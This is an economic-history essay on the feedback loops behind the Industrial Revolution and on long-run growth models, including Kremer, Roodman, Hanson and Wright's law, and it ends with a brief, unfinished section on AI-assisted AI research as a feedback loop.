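Robert Allen explains the Industrial Revolution as a case of induced innovation. In his account, eighteenth-century British workers were expensive and British coal was cheap, so Britain was the best place in the world to sell a machine that used fuel or equipment to save labour. The spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves invented in the 1760s, let one person spin many threads at once. Allen estimated that buying one earned a return of about 38 per cent a year in Britain and 2.5 per cent in France, and lost money in India. Even if French inventors were as clever as British ones, they had little reason to develop it.

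The theory also explains why other countries adopted British machines later. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, so it was economical mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. By the mid-nineteenth century, good engines needed only about 5 pounds and were economical even where coal was expensive. British prices had made the early, wasteful engines worth building, and engineers then improved them until they suited other countries' prices.

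Critics have mostly attacked the evidence on wages. Judy Stephenson found that many of the standard wage figures for London building workers were what contractors charged customers, and that the workers received 20 to 30 per cent less. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners earned little and that their pay hadn't risen much before the spinning jenny arrived. Allen disputed their figures, partly because it is unclear how much yarn a full-time spinner could produce in a day.

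Even accurate wage figures might not show whether British labour was expensive. If a British worker earned 30 per cent more than a French one and did 30 per cent more work, British labour cost no more per unit of work. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda have argued that British workers were better fed and more productive. Many inventions of the period are also hard to see as ways of saving labour, such as a new pottery glaze that gave customers a better plate.

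Cheap coal is less disputed than high wages, but it can't explain advances in trades that used little fuel. Allen's theory therefore works best for steam, iron and perhaps cotton, the industries that the narrow view emphasises.

The economic historians Berg and Hudson propose British colonial trade, and above all the slave plantations of the eighteenth-century Caribbean, as a different outside driver. They argue that fast-growing Atlantic markets gave British artisans a reason to make new and better products. A large market could have encouraged inventors in many trades at once, including those that used little coal.

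### A habit of improvement

Anton Howes, a historian of invention, thinks inventors shared an "improving mentality", a habit of looking for things to make better, which they could apply to any trade. Howes studied 1,452 people who innovated in Britain between 1547 and 1851 and found that at least 80 per cent had been in contact with another innovator before they started. The contacts often worked in different industries, so Howes concluded that people were picking up this mentality as well as technical skills.

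In 1784 Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, talked with some Manchester men about Richard Arkwright's spinning machines. One of them said that the mills would soon spin more cotton than anyone could weave. Cartwright, who by his own account had never seen anyone weave, went home and designed a power loom. He later invented a machine for combing wool.

The conversation conveyed a commercial opportunity as well as an attitude, since Arkwright's machines had created a shortage of weavers and so a market for the loom. Advances in spinning thus enabled advances in weaving, and an improving mentality may explain why a clergyman was the one to respond. The 80 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison group, because many educated people who never invented anything must have known an inventor too.

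In Howes's theory, the shared cause is partly self-reinforcing. At least 83 per cent of the innovators shared their work in some way, and if each of them inspired others, the number of innovators could have grown without any change in wages or markets. Their inventions might still have been parallel, because someone who picks up the habit of innovating from a clockmaker and then improves a plough hasn't necessarily used any of the clockmaker's knowledge.

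In *The Rise of the Engineer*, Hanlon (2022) describes engineers as a group who carried knowledge between trades. They held almost no British patents before 1760, but about 10 per cent in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20 per cent by the 1840s and nearly 30 per cent by the 1860s. They produced more and better patents than other inventors, and each worked across a wider range of technologies. Inventors also became more productive once they began to call themselves engineers. France had no comparable rise in engineers' patenting between 1791 and 1843, although its engineers were similarly productive.

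The rise of professional engineers, who worked on engines, mills and bridges alike, may help explain why so many trades advanced together. But economic growth also helped create the profession. According to the engineering historian A. W. Skempton, Britain before 1760 had too little engineering work to employ a body of trained specialists. Canals, harbours and mills provided that work, and the engineers who built them invented things that encouraged more building, which created a feedback loop.

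### Steam, coal, iron and railways

The best-known account of a feedback loop in the Industrial Revolution links steam engines, coal mines, ironworks and railways. The strength of the loop depends on how much each industry relied on the others.

| Link | What it supplied | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Coal → steam | Cheap fuel for early engines | Expensive coal from elsewhere |
| Steam → coal | Pumps for deep mines, from 1712 | Horses and waterwheels |
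| Coal → iron | Coke for smelting, from 1709 | Charcoal |
| Iron → steam | Iron cylinders, and accurate boring from about 1775 | Brass cylinders and leaky pistons |
| Steam → iron | Air for blast furnaces, from 1776 | Bellows driven by waterwheels |
| Iron → railways | Rolled rails, from 1820 | Cast-iron rails, which cracked |
| Steam → railways | Locomotives, from 1804 | Horses |
| Railways → coal and iron | Cheaper transport and orders for rails | Canals and ships |

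Coal and steam form the simplest loop. Miners used steam pumps to reach deeper coal, the coal kept fuel cheap, and mine owners bought more engines. In 1800, coal mines still had 38 per cent of the country's steam power. Cheap coal helped people start using steam, but a mine owner with heaps of unsaleable coal had little reason to want a more efficient engine. Many of the improvements in fuel use came from Cornwall, where coal was expensive because the tin and copper mines had to bring it in by sea. Arthur Woolf developed efficient high-pressure engines there, but they became worthwhile for cotton mills only after a better boiler appeared in the 1840s.

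Ironmaking and steam power helped improve each other. James Watt patented a far more efficient engine in 1769, but couldn't get a large cylinder bored accurately enough to stop steam leaking past the piston. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a machine for boring cannon, and soon adapted the method to make Watt's cylinders. One of Watt's first commercial engines, in 1776, blew air into one of Wilkinson's furnaces. If Wilkinson's machine had come twenty years later, Watt's engine would probably have been considerably delayed. Ironmasters depended less on steam than Watt did on accurate boring, because they could use waterwheels where they had a good river.

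Railways came too late to explain why the industries began to advance together in the eighteenth century. In 1804 Richard Trevithick's locomotive hauled ten tons of iron in South Wales, but it was too heavy for the cast-iron track. John Birkinshaw patented a stronger rolled rail in 1820, and the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830. Before then, railways couldn't have much effect on the price of coal or the demand for iron.

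Crafts estimated how much steam contributed to the growth of British output per worker, counting both better engines and the extra investment in them.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1860 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Before 1830, steam made almost no difference to national growth. In 1800, Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam power and more than three times as much water power. Cotton mills used only about an eighth of the steam power, or 4,400 horsepower. The early growth of cotton therefore can't have depended much on steam, even though both were growing at the same time.

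A feedback loop can be strong within a small industry and still barely affect the national figures. Steam power grew about 5 per cent a year from 1760 to 1830, but it started from almost nothing. Fuel use per horsepower, a more direct measure of technical progress, fell from 30 pounds an hour in Newcomen's engine to 12.5 in Watt's and about 5 by 1850. That is a little over 1 per cent a year both before and after Watt. Three figures make a very rough series, and fuel was only one of an engine's costs, but they don't suggest that links with coal and iron made engines improve at an increasing rate.

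### Knowing why and knowing how

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that the decisive feedback loop was between two kinds of knowledge. *Propositional knowledge* is knowledge of how nature works, including both scientific laws and simple facts, such as where a mineral occurs. *Prescriptive knowledge* is knowledge of how to do things, such as build a pump or navigate a ship.

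Mokyr argues that people in earlier centuries made important inventions, such as the mechanical clock, but that each burst of progress soon faded. People often knew that a technique worked without knowing why, so they could improve it only by trial and error. During the eighteenth century, more craftsmen read scientific works and more scientists took an interest in workshops. Scientific and practical knowledge then began to make each other more productive, and progress continued.

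Waterwheels show how science and engineering could advance each other even when the science was wrong. In 1704 the French mathematician Antoine Parent calculated that a wheel standing in a stream could capture at most 4/27, or about 15 per cent, of the water's power. His calculation was wrong but useful, because engineers learned from it what to measure. The engineer John Smeaton tested the question with models in the 1750s and found that wheels could do much better, especially if the water fell onto them from above. Traditional waterwheels were about 30 to 40 per cent efficient, and improved designs reached 60 to 80 per cent. Smeaton's measurements also gave mathematicians better data on moving water to explain.

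Theory could also mislead people. A suction pump cannot raise water more than about 10 metres, but some scholars concluded that it could raise water to any height because they held that nature abhors a vacuum. If many theories were this bad, a craftsman who relied on them might do worse than one who ignored them. For this reason, Mokyr expects that science at first had a neutral or negative effect on technology.

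The steam engine shows how slow the feedback between technology and science could be. In 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's first engine, Sadi Carnot based a theory of heat on what engines could and couldn't do. Engineers didn't get a full explanation of why high-pressure steam saved fuel until about 1850, when many of them were already using it.

### A test with book titles

A few good stories can't establish how common such exchanges were. Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, looked for them in about 300,000 English publication titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles then averaged about 55 words and often filled the front page with a summary of the book.

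Koschnick used a language model trained mainly on historical texts, which knows, for example, that a "fire engine" could be a steam engine. The model turns each title into a list of 768 numbers, so that titles with similar meanings have similar lists. Two ratios then stand in for innovation and spillovers:

innovation = similarity to later titles in the same field / similarity to earlier titles in the same field

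spillover received = similarity to recent titles of the other kind of knowledge / the same similarity for comparable earlier titles in its own field

Suppose a book on pumps has an average similarity of 0.60 to technical books from the next twenty years and 0.50 to earlier ones. Its innovation score is 1.2, which means the field moved towards it. If its similarity to recent scientific works is 0.44, and comparable earlier technical books scored 0.40, its spillover score is 1.1.

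Koschnick then tested whether technical titles that drew more on science, and scientific titles that drew more on technical knowledge, were more innovative than other titles from the same field and year. The main comparisons used about 3,000 titles in each direction. Before 1720, technical works that drew more on science were less innovative. The relationship became positive around 1740, and by 1760–79 a doubling of the spillover score was associated with 10.6 per cent more innovation. Scientific works that drew more on technical knowledge were no more innovative before 1740, but by 1760–79 a doubling was associated with 8.3 per cent more innovation. The timing is close to what Mokyr predicted.

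Changes in writing style could produce a similar pattern, so Koschnick ran the same test on spillovers from poetry, drama, prophecies and a dozen other unrelated fields. None showed a comparable rise. Koschnick also tested all of the catalogue's more than 40 other subjects. For 1760–79, none had as large an effect on either technical or scientific works. In the previous twenty years only medicine did, and only for scientific works, though medicine could itself count as knowledge of nature. The main results also held after another language model rewrote every title in a simpler style.

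These checks make style an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out a shared cause that affected only part of a field. In 1714 Parliament offered a large prize for a way to find longitude at sea. Authors who sought the prize would have drawn more on astronomy than other writers on navigation, and later authors would have taken up the same topic. Their books would score highly on both measures even if astronomy had not made them more inventive. This is a concern because navigation, scientific instruments and astronomy were among the fields with the strongest effects.

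The innovation measure is also noisy. Its correlation with the number of later references to eighteenth-century patents is only 0.02, although more innovative patents received more references on average. When Koschnick included patents among the technical works that scientific authors could draw on, the estimate for 1760–79 was no longer statistically significant.

Koschnick found that patents drawing more on science were more innovative, but only from 1760. The link was strongest in engines, food, glass, metals, mining, pottery and ships, and there was no significant effect in textiles. Mokyr's loop may therefore help explain innovation in many of the smaller trades that Temin emphasised, but the evidence for it is weakest in cotton, the period's most spectacular success.

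Even if both effects are causal, they don't show that the loop could sustain growth. The two elasticities, 0.146 and 0.114, measure how much more innovative one book was than others of its year, depending on what it borrowed. Their product, about 0.02, isn't the strength of the loop, because neither elasticity measures how one field's whole stock of knowledge affected the other's output of new ideas. The measure also needs twenty years of later titles, so it stops in 1780, before most of the Industrial Revolution.

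### Why Britain grew faster than France

*Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution* (Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann, 2026) compares Britain and France using about 12,500 British and 11,000 French patents. The patents contain no systematic citations, so the paper maps the links between technologies by following inventors. If people who patented pumps had often patented steam engines before, the map has a strong link from steam engines to pumps. The method reproduces a modern citation network well. The British and French maps are similar, with steam engines and railways near the centre and wigs and coffins at the edge.

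An earlier draft, *Why Britain?*, argued that Britain gained from working on technologies near the centre of the network, where each advance helped many others. The April 2026 version gives the network a much smaller role. It focuses on how hard it was for would-be inventors to acquire the knowledge they needed through apprenticeships, books or scientific societies. Rosenberger and colleagues estimate that this knowledge was easier to acquire in Britain for about 80 per cent of technologies.

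A simulation then compared two economies that started with the same technology, one with Britain's access to knowledge and the other with France's. If each country had relied only on its own technology, Britain would have grown about 1 percentage point a year faster for the first two or three decades. But French producers used British inventions, which cut the advantage to about half a point at first and a tenth of a point after three decades. British industry actually grew 0.6 to 1.2 points a year faster than French industry between 1815 and the 1860s, so access to knowledge could explain part of the gap.

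Rosenberger and colleagues added the differences between Britain and France one at a time to see where Britain's advantage came from. France had twice as many people and so more potential inventors, which on its own would have made France grow several points faster. Britain's better average access to knowledge more than made up for this and put it 0.3 points ahead. Britain's access was especially good in technologies that many industries used, which raised its lead to about 1 point. It was also especially good in technologies that supplied goods on which consumers spent heavily, which raised the lead further. Adding the links between technologies hardly changed Britain's initial lead and later made it smaller. They conclude that the *pattern* of British strengths mattered mainly because those technologies contributed more to consumption, and less because they helped inventors in other fields.

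This is evidence against the idea that Britain pulled ahead because it had a stronger feedback loop between technologies. It provides little evidence about whether such loops kept growth going in both countries, because the model assumes they did. In the model, what inventors learn from existing technologies exactly offsets the rising difficulty of further progress, which has the same effect as a φ of 1.

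The estimates also can't separate the effect of access to knowledge from that of the prices Allen emphasizes. Rosenberger and colleagues didn't observe what it cost to become an inventor. They inferred it from how much people patented, after allowing for the network, population and the size of each market. If British inventors took out more steam patents because coal was cheap, this would appear in the model as easier access to knowledge about steam. As a check, they counted books and found that Britain's estimated advantage was larger in technologies with more English than French publications. The relationship was statistically significant but explained only about 4 per cent of the variation.

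*Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, a review of books by Allen and Mokyr, suggests that their theories may be complementary. Both seem to apply to Watt's engine. Watt began by repairing a model of Newcomen's engine for the University of Glasgow, where the chemist Joseph Black was studying heat. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged many customers a third of the value of the coal they saved, so the engine earned most where coal was expensive, and Cornish mines became important early buyers. Scientific contacts helped Watt understand the problem and fuel prices made his solution profitable, but he also needed Wilkinson's boring machine to build the engine.

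Cotton had fewer of these connections. The early mills ran mostly on water, and Koschnick found no clear gain from science in textile patents. Spinning and weaving machines created a need for each other, but prices, markets and ordinary tinkering probably explain more of cotton's early progress than of steam's. So cotton and steam could have advanced in the same decades for largely different reasons, and come to depend on each other only once steam was cheap enough to run the mills.

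## What the long historical record can predict

In 1800, a forecaster would have needed different information for each industry to judge how long British cotton and steam power would keep growing. Cotton depended heavily on prices and export markets, while steam depended more on whether engineers could make better cylinders and boilers. A curve fitted to either industry's past output would not have contained this information.

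Predicting parallel innovations depends on watching what drives them. Patents for processing Indian cotton surged during the American Civil War and fell back soon afterward, however useful the new machines were.

To forecast the effects of one-way enabling, we need to know the lag and how many uses remain. For example, if the share of products with a certain sensor has risen from 5 to 40 per cent, it has doubled three times and can double only once more.

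A forecaster who relies on a feedback loop needs to know how strong it is and check that every link still works. The loop between population and technology has the longest record, but one of its links has failed.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model from two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: when technology improves, population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. Let output be

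*Y* = *A* × *p*^(1 − *γ*)

where *A* is technology, *p* is population and *γ* (gamma) is land's share of income. The amount of land is fixed. Output per person is then *A*/*p*^*γ*, and it stays at subsistence only if *p*^*γ* grows as fast as *A*. Population therefore grows 1/*γ* times as fast as technology. If land's share is one-third, technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people.

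The other assumption is that each person is equally likely to invent something, whatever the size of the population. Everyone can use each invention, so twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast:

*A*′/*A* = *c* × *p*

where *c* is a constant. Putting the two together gives

*p*′/*p* = (*c*/*γ*) × *p*

The growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which makes growth hyperbolic. Von Foerster fitted a similar curve without an economic explanation for it.

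Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. On average, population growth was 0.524 percentage points faster for each additional billion people. The last column of the table applies that figure to the population at each date.

| Year | Population (millions) | Actual growth until the next estimate (% a year) | Growth at 0.524 points per billion people |
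|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1930 | 1,987 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

If the relationship had continued from 1960, population would have reached infinity in about 63 years.

Technology might have accelerated by itself and caused population to grow faster too, so the fit alone doesn't prove that people were the cause. Kremer calculated that this would require a φ of about 4. At that value, each doubling of technology makes its growth rate eight times as high, but nothing like that happened when technology roughly doubled after the Second World War.

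The population loop can accelerate growth even when φ is below 1. In the more general version of the model, the population growth rate is proportional to *p*^(1 − *γ*(1 − *φ*)). With land's share at one-third, the exponent is 1 when φ is 1 and two-thirds when φ is 0, so growth accelerates in both cases. When φ is −2, close to the estimate for the modern American economy, the exponent is zero and population grows exponentially at a constant rate.

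Kremer's other evidence comes from regions that lost contact when the ice age ended and rising seas covered the land between them. If population drives invention, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by about 1500, when European voyages reconnected them.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
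| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians had boomerangs and spear-throwers, and Tasmanians had neither tool. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The two rankings would match across all five regions by chance alone once in 120 times.

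Five places are a very small sample, and Kremer's model predicts the ranking of their population densities better than the densities themselves. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World's density, it predicted only about a sixth of the Americas' actual density. A larger landmass also has more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which would support a denser population even if its people were no more inventive.

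Separate evidence supports the Malthusian link. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries that differed in how naturally productive their land was and how early their people took up farming. Before 1500, better land and better technology led to denser populations but not to clearly higher incomes.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The simple model assumes that population catches up with technology immediately. In Kremer's fuller version, population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, income per person starts to rise. Richer parents eventually choose to have fewer children, and population growth slows. The acceleration therefore ends because incomes have risen, without any famine or shortage of land.

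The world has followed this path. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2 per cent a year and was below 1 per cent by 2020. Women now have 2.3 children on average, compared with 3.3 in 1990, and IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports a United Nations projection that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Even that may be too high, since the United Nations' projection for 2100 has already fallen by 700 million in a decade.

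Better technology now raises incomes but not the number of potential inventors, so unless φ is at least 1, growth will fade once the number of researchers stops rising.

### One equation for twelve thousand years

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a similar idea to the output of the whole world. In simplified form, the model is

growth rate of output = *s* × *Y*^*B* + *δ* + random shocks

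where *s* reflects how much output people reinvest, *δ* (delta) allows for decay, and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero and accelerates if *B* is positive. The shocks matter because a plague or a bad century delays everything that comes after it.

From estimates covering 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman derives a preferred value of 0.55 for *B*, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the reinvestment term by 46 per cent. In the model, output has an even chance of reaching infinity by 2047 and is almost certain to reach it eventually.

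Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and he points out that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model would have predicted, while growth since 1960 has fallen further and further behind its predictions. Leaving shocks aside, a *B* of 0.55 and an explosion in 2047 imply that the world economy should have been growing about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. In Roodman's data, it doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 per cent a year.

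Higher output no longer leads to more people, which would explain this shortfall. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that growth models with diminishing returns to research predict accelerating growth while more output leads to more people, and steady growth when population grows at a steady rate. Roodman's equation contains only total output, so it can't account for the change in how population responds to output.

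Roodman concludes more cautiously that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Adding a natural resource that production uses up makes the simulated economy take off and then collapse to nothing. The growth in the long record could therefore lead to a crash as easily as to abundance.

### A sequence of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits the same kind of history with a few separate periods of exponential growth, three in Hanson's preferred version.

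| Mode | Output doubles every | Becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

This version had an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, though it also had more adjustable parameters. The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another jump of similar size would make output double every one to two weeks. In a later version of Hanson's paper, the estimated doubling time is days rather than weeks.

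Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls Hanson's analysis the main attempt its author knows of to explore whether a still faster growth mode could follow. The forecast rests on very few transitions, and the narrow range of doubling times is largely due to luck. The timing is even less certain. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, the preferred model put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. It also predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold.

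The full version of the model can now be tested too. It predicted that farming and industry would contribute equally in 2020, which implies world economic growth of about 5.5 per cent a year. Actual growth was considerably slower.

Under Hanson's model, a new growth mode should first appear as a small part of the economy that grows at its own fast rate for a long time before it affects the total. But Hanson notes that fast-growing sectors nearly always slow down as they run into the limits of the wider economy, so a single booming industry is weak evidence of a new mode.

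### How much the early data can bear

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC back to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. The figures for earlier periods are no more reliable. Roodman shows that the estimate of one million people in 300,000 BC comes from multiplying an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre by an assumed inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres.

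Garfinkel also fitted a growth equation to the population data up to 1700, leaving out the Industrial Revolution. The exponent corresponding to *B* was between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range consistent with steady exponential growth, slowing growth or accelerating growth.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against an exponent of 1, but that any exponent above zero is enough for growth to accelerate without limit. Garfinkel accepted this.

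The researcher Paul Christiano offered a simpler test of whether growth sped up. If the world grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have meant 13,000-fold growth. Kremer's figures show population growing only about 42-fold in that time, so growth must have sped up. But Christiano conceded that the estimate for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the world only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth, and errors in the data could account for the remaining gap between 100-fold and 42-fold.

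Garfinkel also doubts that a single loop can explain all of history. Farming societies grew mainly by clearing land and spreading better crops, and they got nearly all their energy from plants and animals. Industrial societies had fossil fuels and organised research. China had about thirty times as many people as Britain and similar technology, yet Britain produced most of the key inventions. To Garfinkel, the shift to industry looks more like a one-off change in how growth works than the continuation of an old trend.

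Kremer's model can account for some of this. It allows institutions to differ between countries, and it treats all regions in contact as one pool of ideas, so it doesn't predict that the most populous country will lead. Christiano added that a series of separate growth modes needs more parameters than a smooth acceleration with random shocks, and that the belief in sharp revolutions is partly folklore.

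The two explanations can also be combined, as in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999). In its model, more people produce more ideas and ideas support more people, and institutions that reward inventors also improve. Better institutions were the most important factor in the model's move to modern growth.

Rejecting the hyperbola doesn't rule out another acceleration. Garfinkel notes that someone who simply counted two past jumps should think at least one more is more likely than not. But we can infer almost nothing from that count about when the next jump would happen or what would cause it.

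### Two centuries of steady growth

The most reliable part of the record shows steady growth. Roodman puts growth in American income per person at an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, and it has been close to 2 per cent since 1870. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to income per person raised to the power of 0.55, the nearly seventeenfold rise in income between 1870 and 2014 would have pushed it from 2 per cent to more than 9 per cent.

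Growth in America's *total* output has probably slowed. The US population grew 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s and 0.7 per cent a year in the 2010s. If income per person grew at its average rate in both decades, growth in total output fell from about 4.6 to 2.4 per cent a year.

Data from one country can't fully test a worldwide loop, because Americans use ideas from everywhere. Roodman suggests that the steady period may be a temporary departure from a much longer acceleration. Although two hundred years is short compared with twelve thousand, the relevant measure in a hyperbolic model is how many times the economy has doubled. World output doubled only about fifteen times between 10,000 BC and 2019, and several of those doublings happened after 1870, so the steady period is a large part of the relevant evidence.

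Past growth doesn't guarantee another century at 2 per cent, since much of it came from sources such as more schooling and a rising share of people working as researchers. The number of researchers and their productivity are better guides to the next few decades than a growth curve that goes back to the beginning of farming.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a much bolder prediction in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He wrote that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

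The argument starts from the true premise that each stage of technology provides the tools for the next, but this also holds for technologies whose progress is slowing down.

Kurzweil then claims that the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. In the essay's model, the speed of computers is proportional to knowledge of how to build them, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the speed of computers. Computer speed therefore increases by a constant percentage each year. But this result depends on a loop strength of exactly 1, which Kurzweil assumes without measuring.

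Kurzweil also assumes that successful technologies attract exponentially growing resources, which makes the growth rate itself rise. Spending on computers did increase enormously, but an industry can't grow faster than the economy forever. If an industry accounts for 1 per cent of all spending and that share grows by 10 per cent a year, it will account for all spending within 49 years.

Kurzweil accepts that any single method eventually reaches its limits, but claims that a new one then takes over, as happened in computing with relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Other technologies haven't had such a succession. Airliners, for example, are no faster today than they were in the 1960s. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Anton Howes made a similar point about tractors, which bring large gains to the first farms that buy them and smaller gains to later ones, until no farms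 are left to convert. Growth then continues only if other improvements arrive soon enough, and the earlier success of tractors doesn't ensure that they will.

Finally, Kurzweil extends the law from computing to technology in general and to biological evolution. One of the essay's charts shows the gaps between major events getting shorter, from the origin of life to the personal computer. Charts like this can mislead because people remember recent events in finer detail. A list with one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago and one from 10 years ago has gaps of 900 and 90 years. Somebody who made the same kind of list in 1700 would have found the same acceleration up to their own time.

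Kurzweil also had better evidence, including measured trends in computing speed, memory, data transmission and DNA sequencing. Several of these technologies use chips, so some of their progress comes from better chips without improving chips in return. DNA sequencing, for example, would have progressed more slowly if chips had stopped improving in 1990, but a halt in DNA sequencing would have had little effect on chips. Many technologies can improve at the same time because they all use one fast-improving technology, or because their markets are all growing. To show that they form one loop, Kurzweil would have needed evidence that progress in the technologies that use chips also improves chips, and by enough to offset diminishing returns.

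### Why falling costs are ambiguous

The cost of a technology is easier to measure than its rate of progress, and costs often fall along a remarkably smooth curve. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law treats experience as the cause:

cost = *a* × *X*^(−*w*)

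where *X* is the total number ever made, and *a* and *w* are constants. The alternative, a generalised form of Moore's law, says that costs simply fall with time:

cost = *b* × *e*^(−*mt*)

If production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, then cumulative production *X* grows at that rate too, and Wright's law becomes cost = *b* × *e*^(−*wgt*). This is the same as Moore's law with *m* = *wg*.

Wright's law and Moore's law imply different causes of falling technology costs. Under Wright's law, sales can form a feedback loop in which more production lowers costs and lower costs attract more buyers. Under Moore's law, costs fall for reasons other than the amount produced, so a subsidy that raises sales doesn't make the technology cheaper to produce.

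Suppose production of a battery has long doubled every three years, and its cost has fallen 20 per cent with each doubling. Both laws fit this record perfectly. The table shows what each predicts for the next nine years, starting from a cost of 100.

| Production from now on | Cost after nine years, Wright | Cost after nine years, Moore |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | 70 | 51 |
| Doubles every 3 years, as before | 51 | 51 |
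| Doubles every 18 months | 33 | 51 |

A government deciding whether to subsidise the battery needs to choose between the laws, though a forecaster who expects the past to continue does not. Finding that costs fall as production rises doesn't prove that production lowers costs, because people also buy more when prices fall. If each 1 per cent fall in price raised sales by about 3.1 per cent, improvements unrelated to production would be enough to produce the same pattern.

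Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues compared the laws in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). For each of 62 technologies, they used only the data up to various past dates to forecast later costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind. Production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, so the test could hardly separate the two.

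The Second World War provides a better test because the American government ordered weapons according to military need, largely regardless of whether they were getting cheaper. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer used this to estimate that experience accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs and a general trend over time for the other half. Producing more therefore does seem to make things cheaper, but a forecaster who credited the whole decline to experience would expect a subsidy to reduce costs about twice as much as it could. The war was also unusual because factories were expanding very quickly, and some of the general trend may have come from manufacturers of different weapons learning from one another.

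### Forecasting from neighbouring technologies

If technologies influence one another, studying several together should improve forecasts. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological Interdependencies Predict Innovation Dynamics*, tested this on American patents from 1836 to 2017. In their model, a field's rate of innovation depends on the rates in the fields it relies on. They compared its forecasts with those of simpler models that used only each field's own history.

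The network improved predictability by 20 per cent on average when the model used only past data. The improvement rose to 28 per cent when Pichler and colleagues gave the model the future innovation rates of neighbouring fields. Forecasters don't have that information, so 20 per cent is the relevant figure for them. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing what neighbouring fields have already done.

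Pichler and colleagues conclude that a government that wants to support a technology should also consider related fields. The forecasts alone don't justify this conclusion, because innovation in one field can also predict innovation in another when the two merely share a market, and subsidizing one would then do nothing for the other.

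## AI research as a feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that an explosion might not follow even if machines did all the research, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last, or the machines could spend most of their time waiting for something they can't speed up.

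AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. They have also bought many more chips and hired many more people every year, which would have improved the models anyway.

### From better algorithms to faster research

A model's abilities depend partly on *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train it, and partly on *algorithmic efficiency*, how well the training methods use that compute. If a company finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute, its algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

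Better algorithms give a company a more capable model from the same chips. The company's researchers use the model to write code and run experiments, so they find the next improvement in algorithms sooner. As with chips and design software, growth accelerates by itself if the strength of this loop plus φ is above 1, where φ is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one from the research organisation Forethought, which estimated that φ alone is below 1.

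How much a model helps depends on the task. In 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, its family of models, could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much worse at choosing goals. But its judgement was improving. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

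### Chips, money and staff

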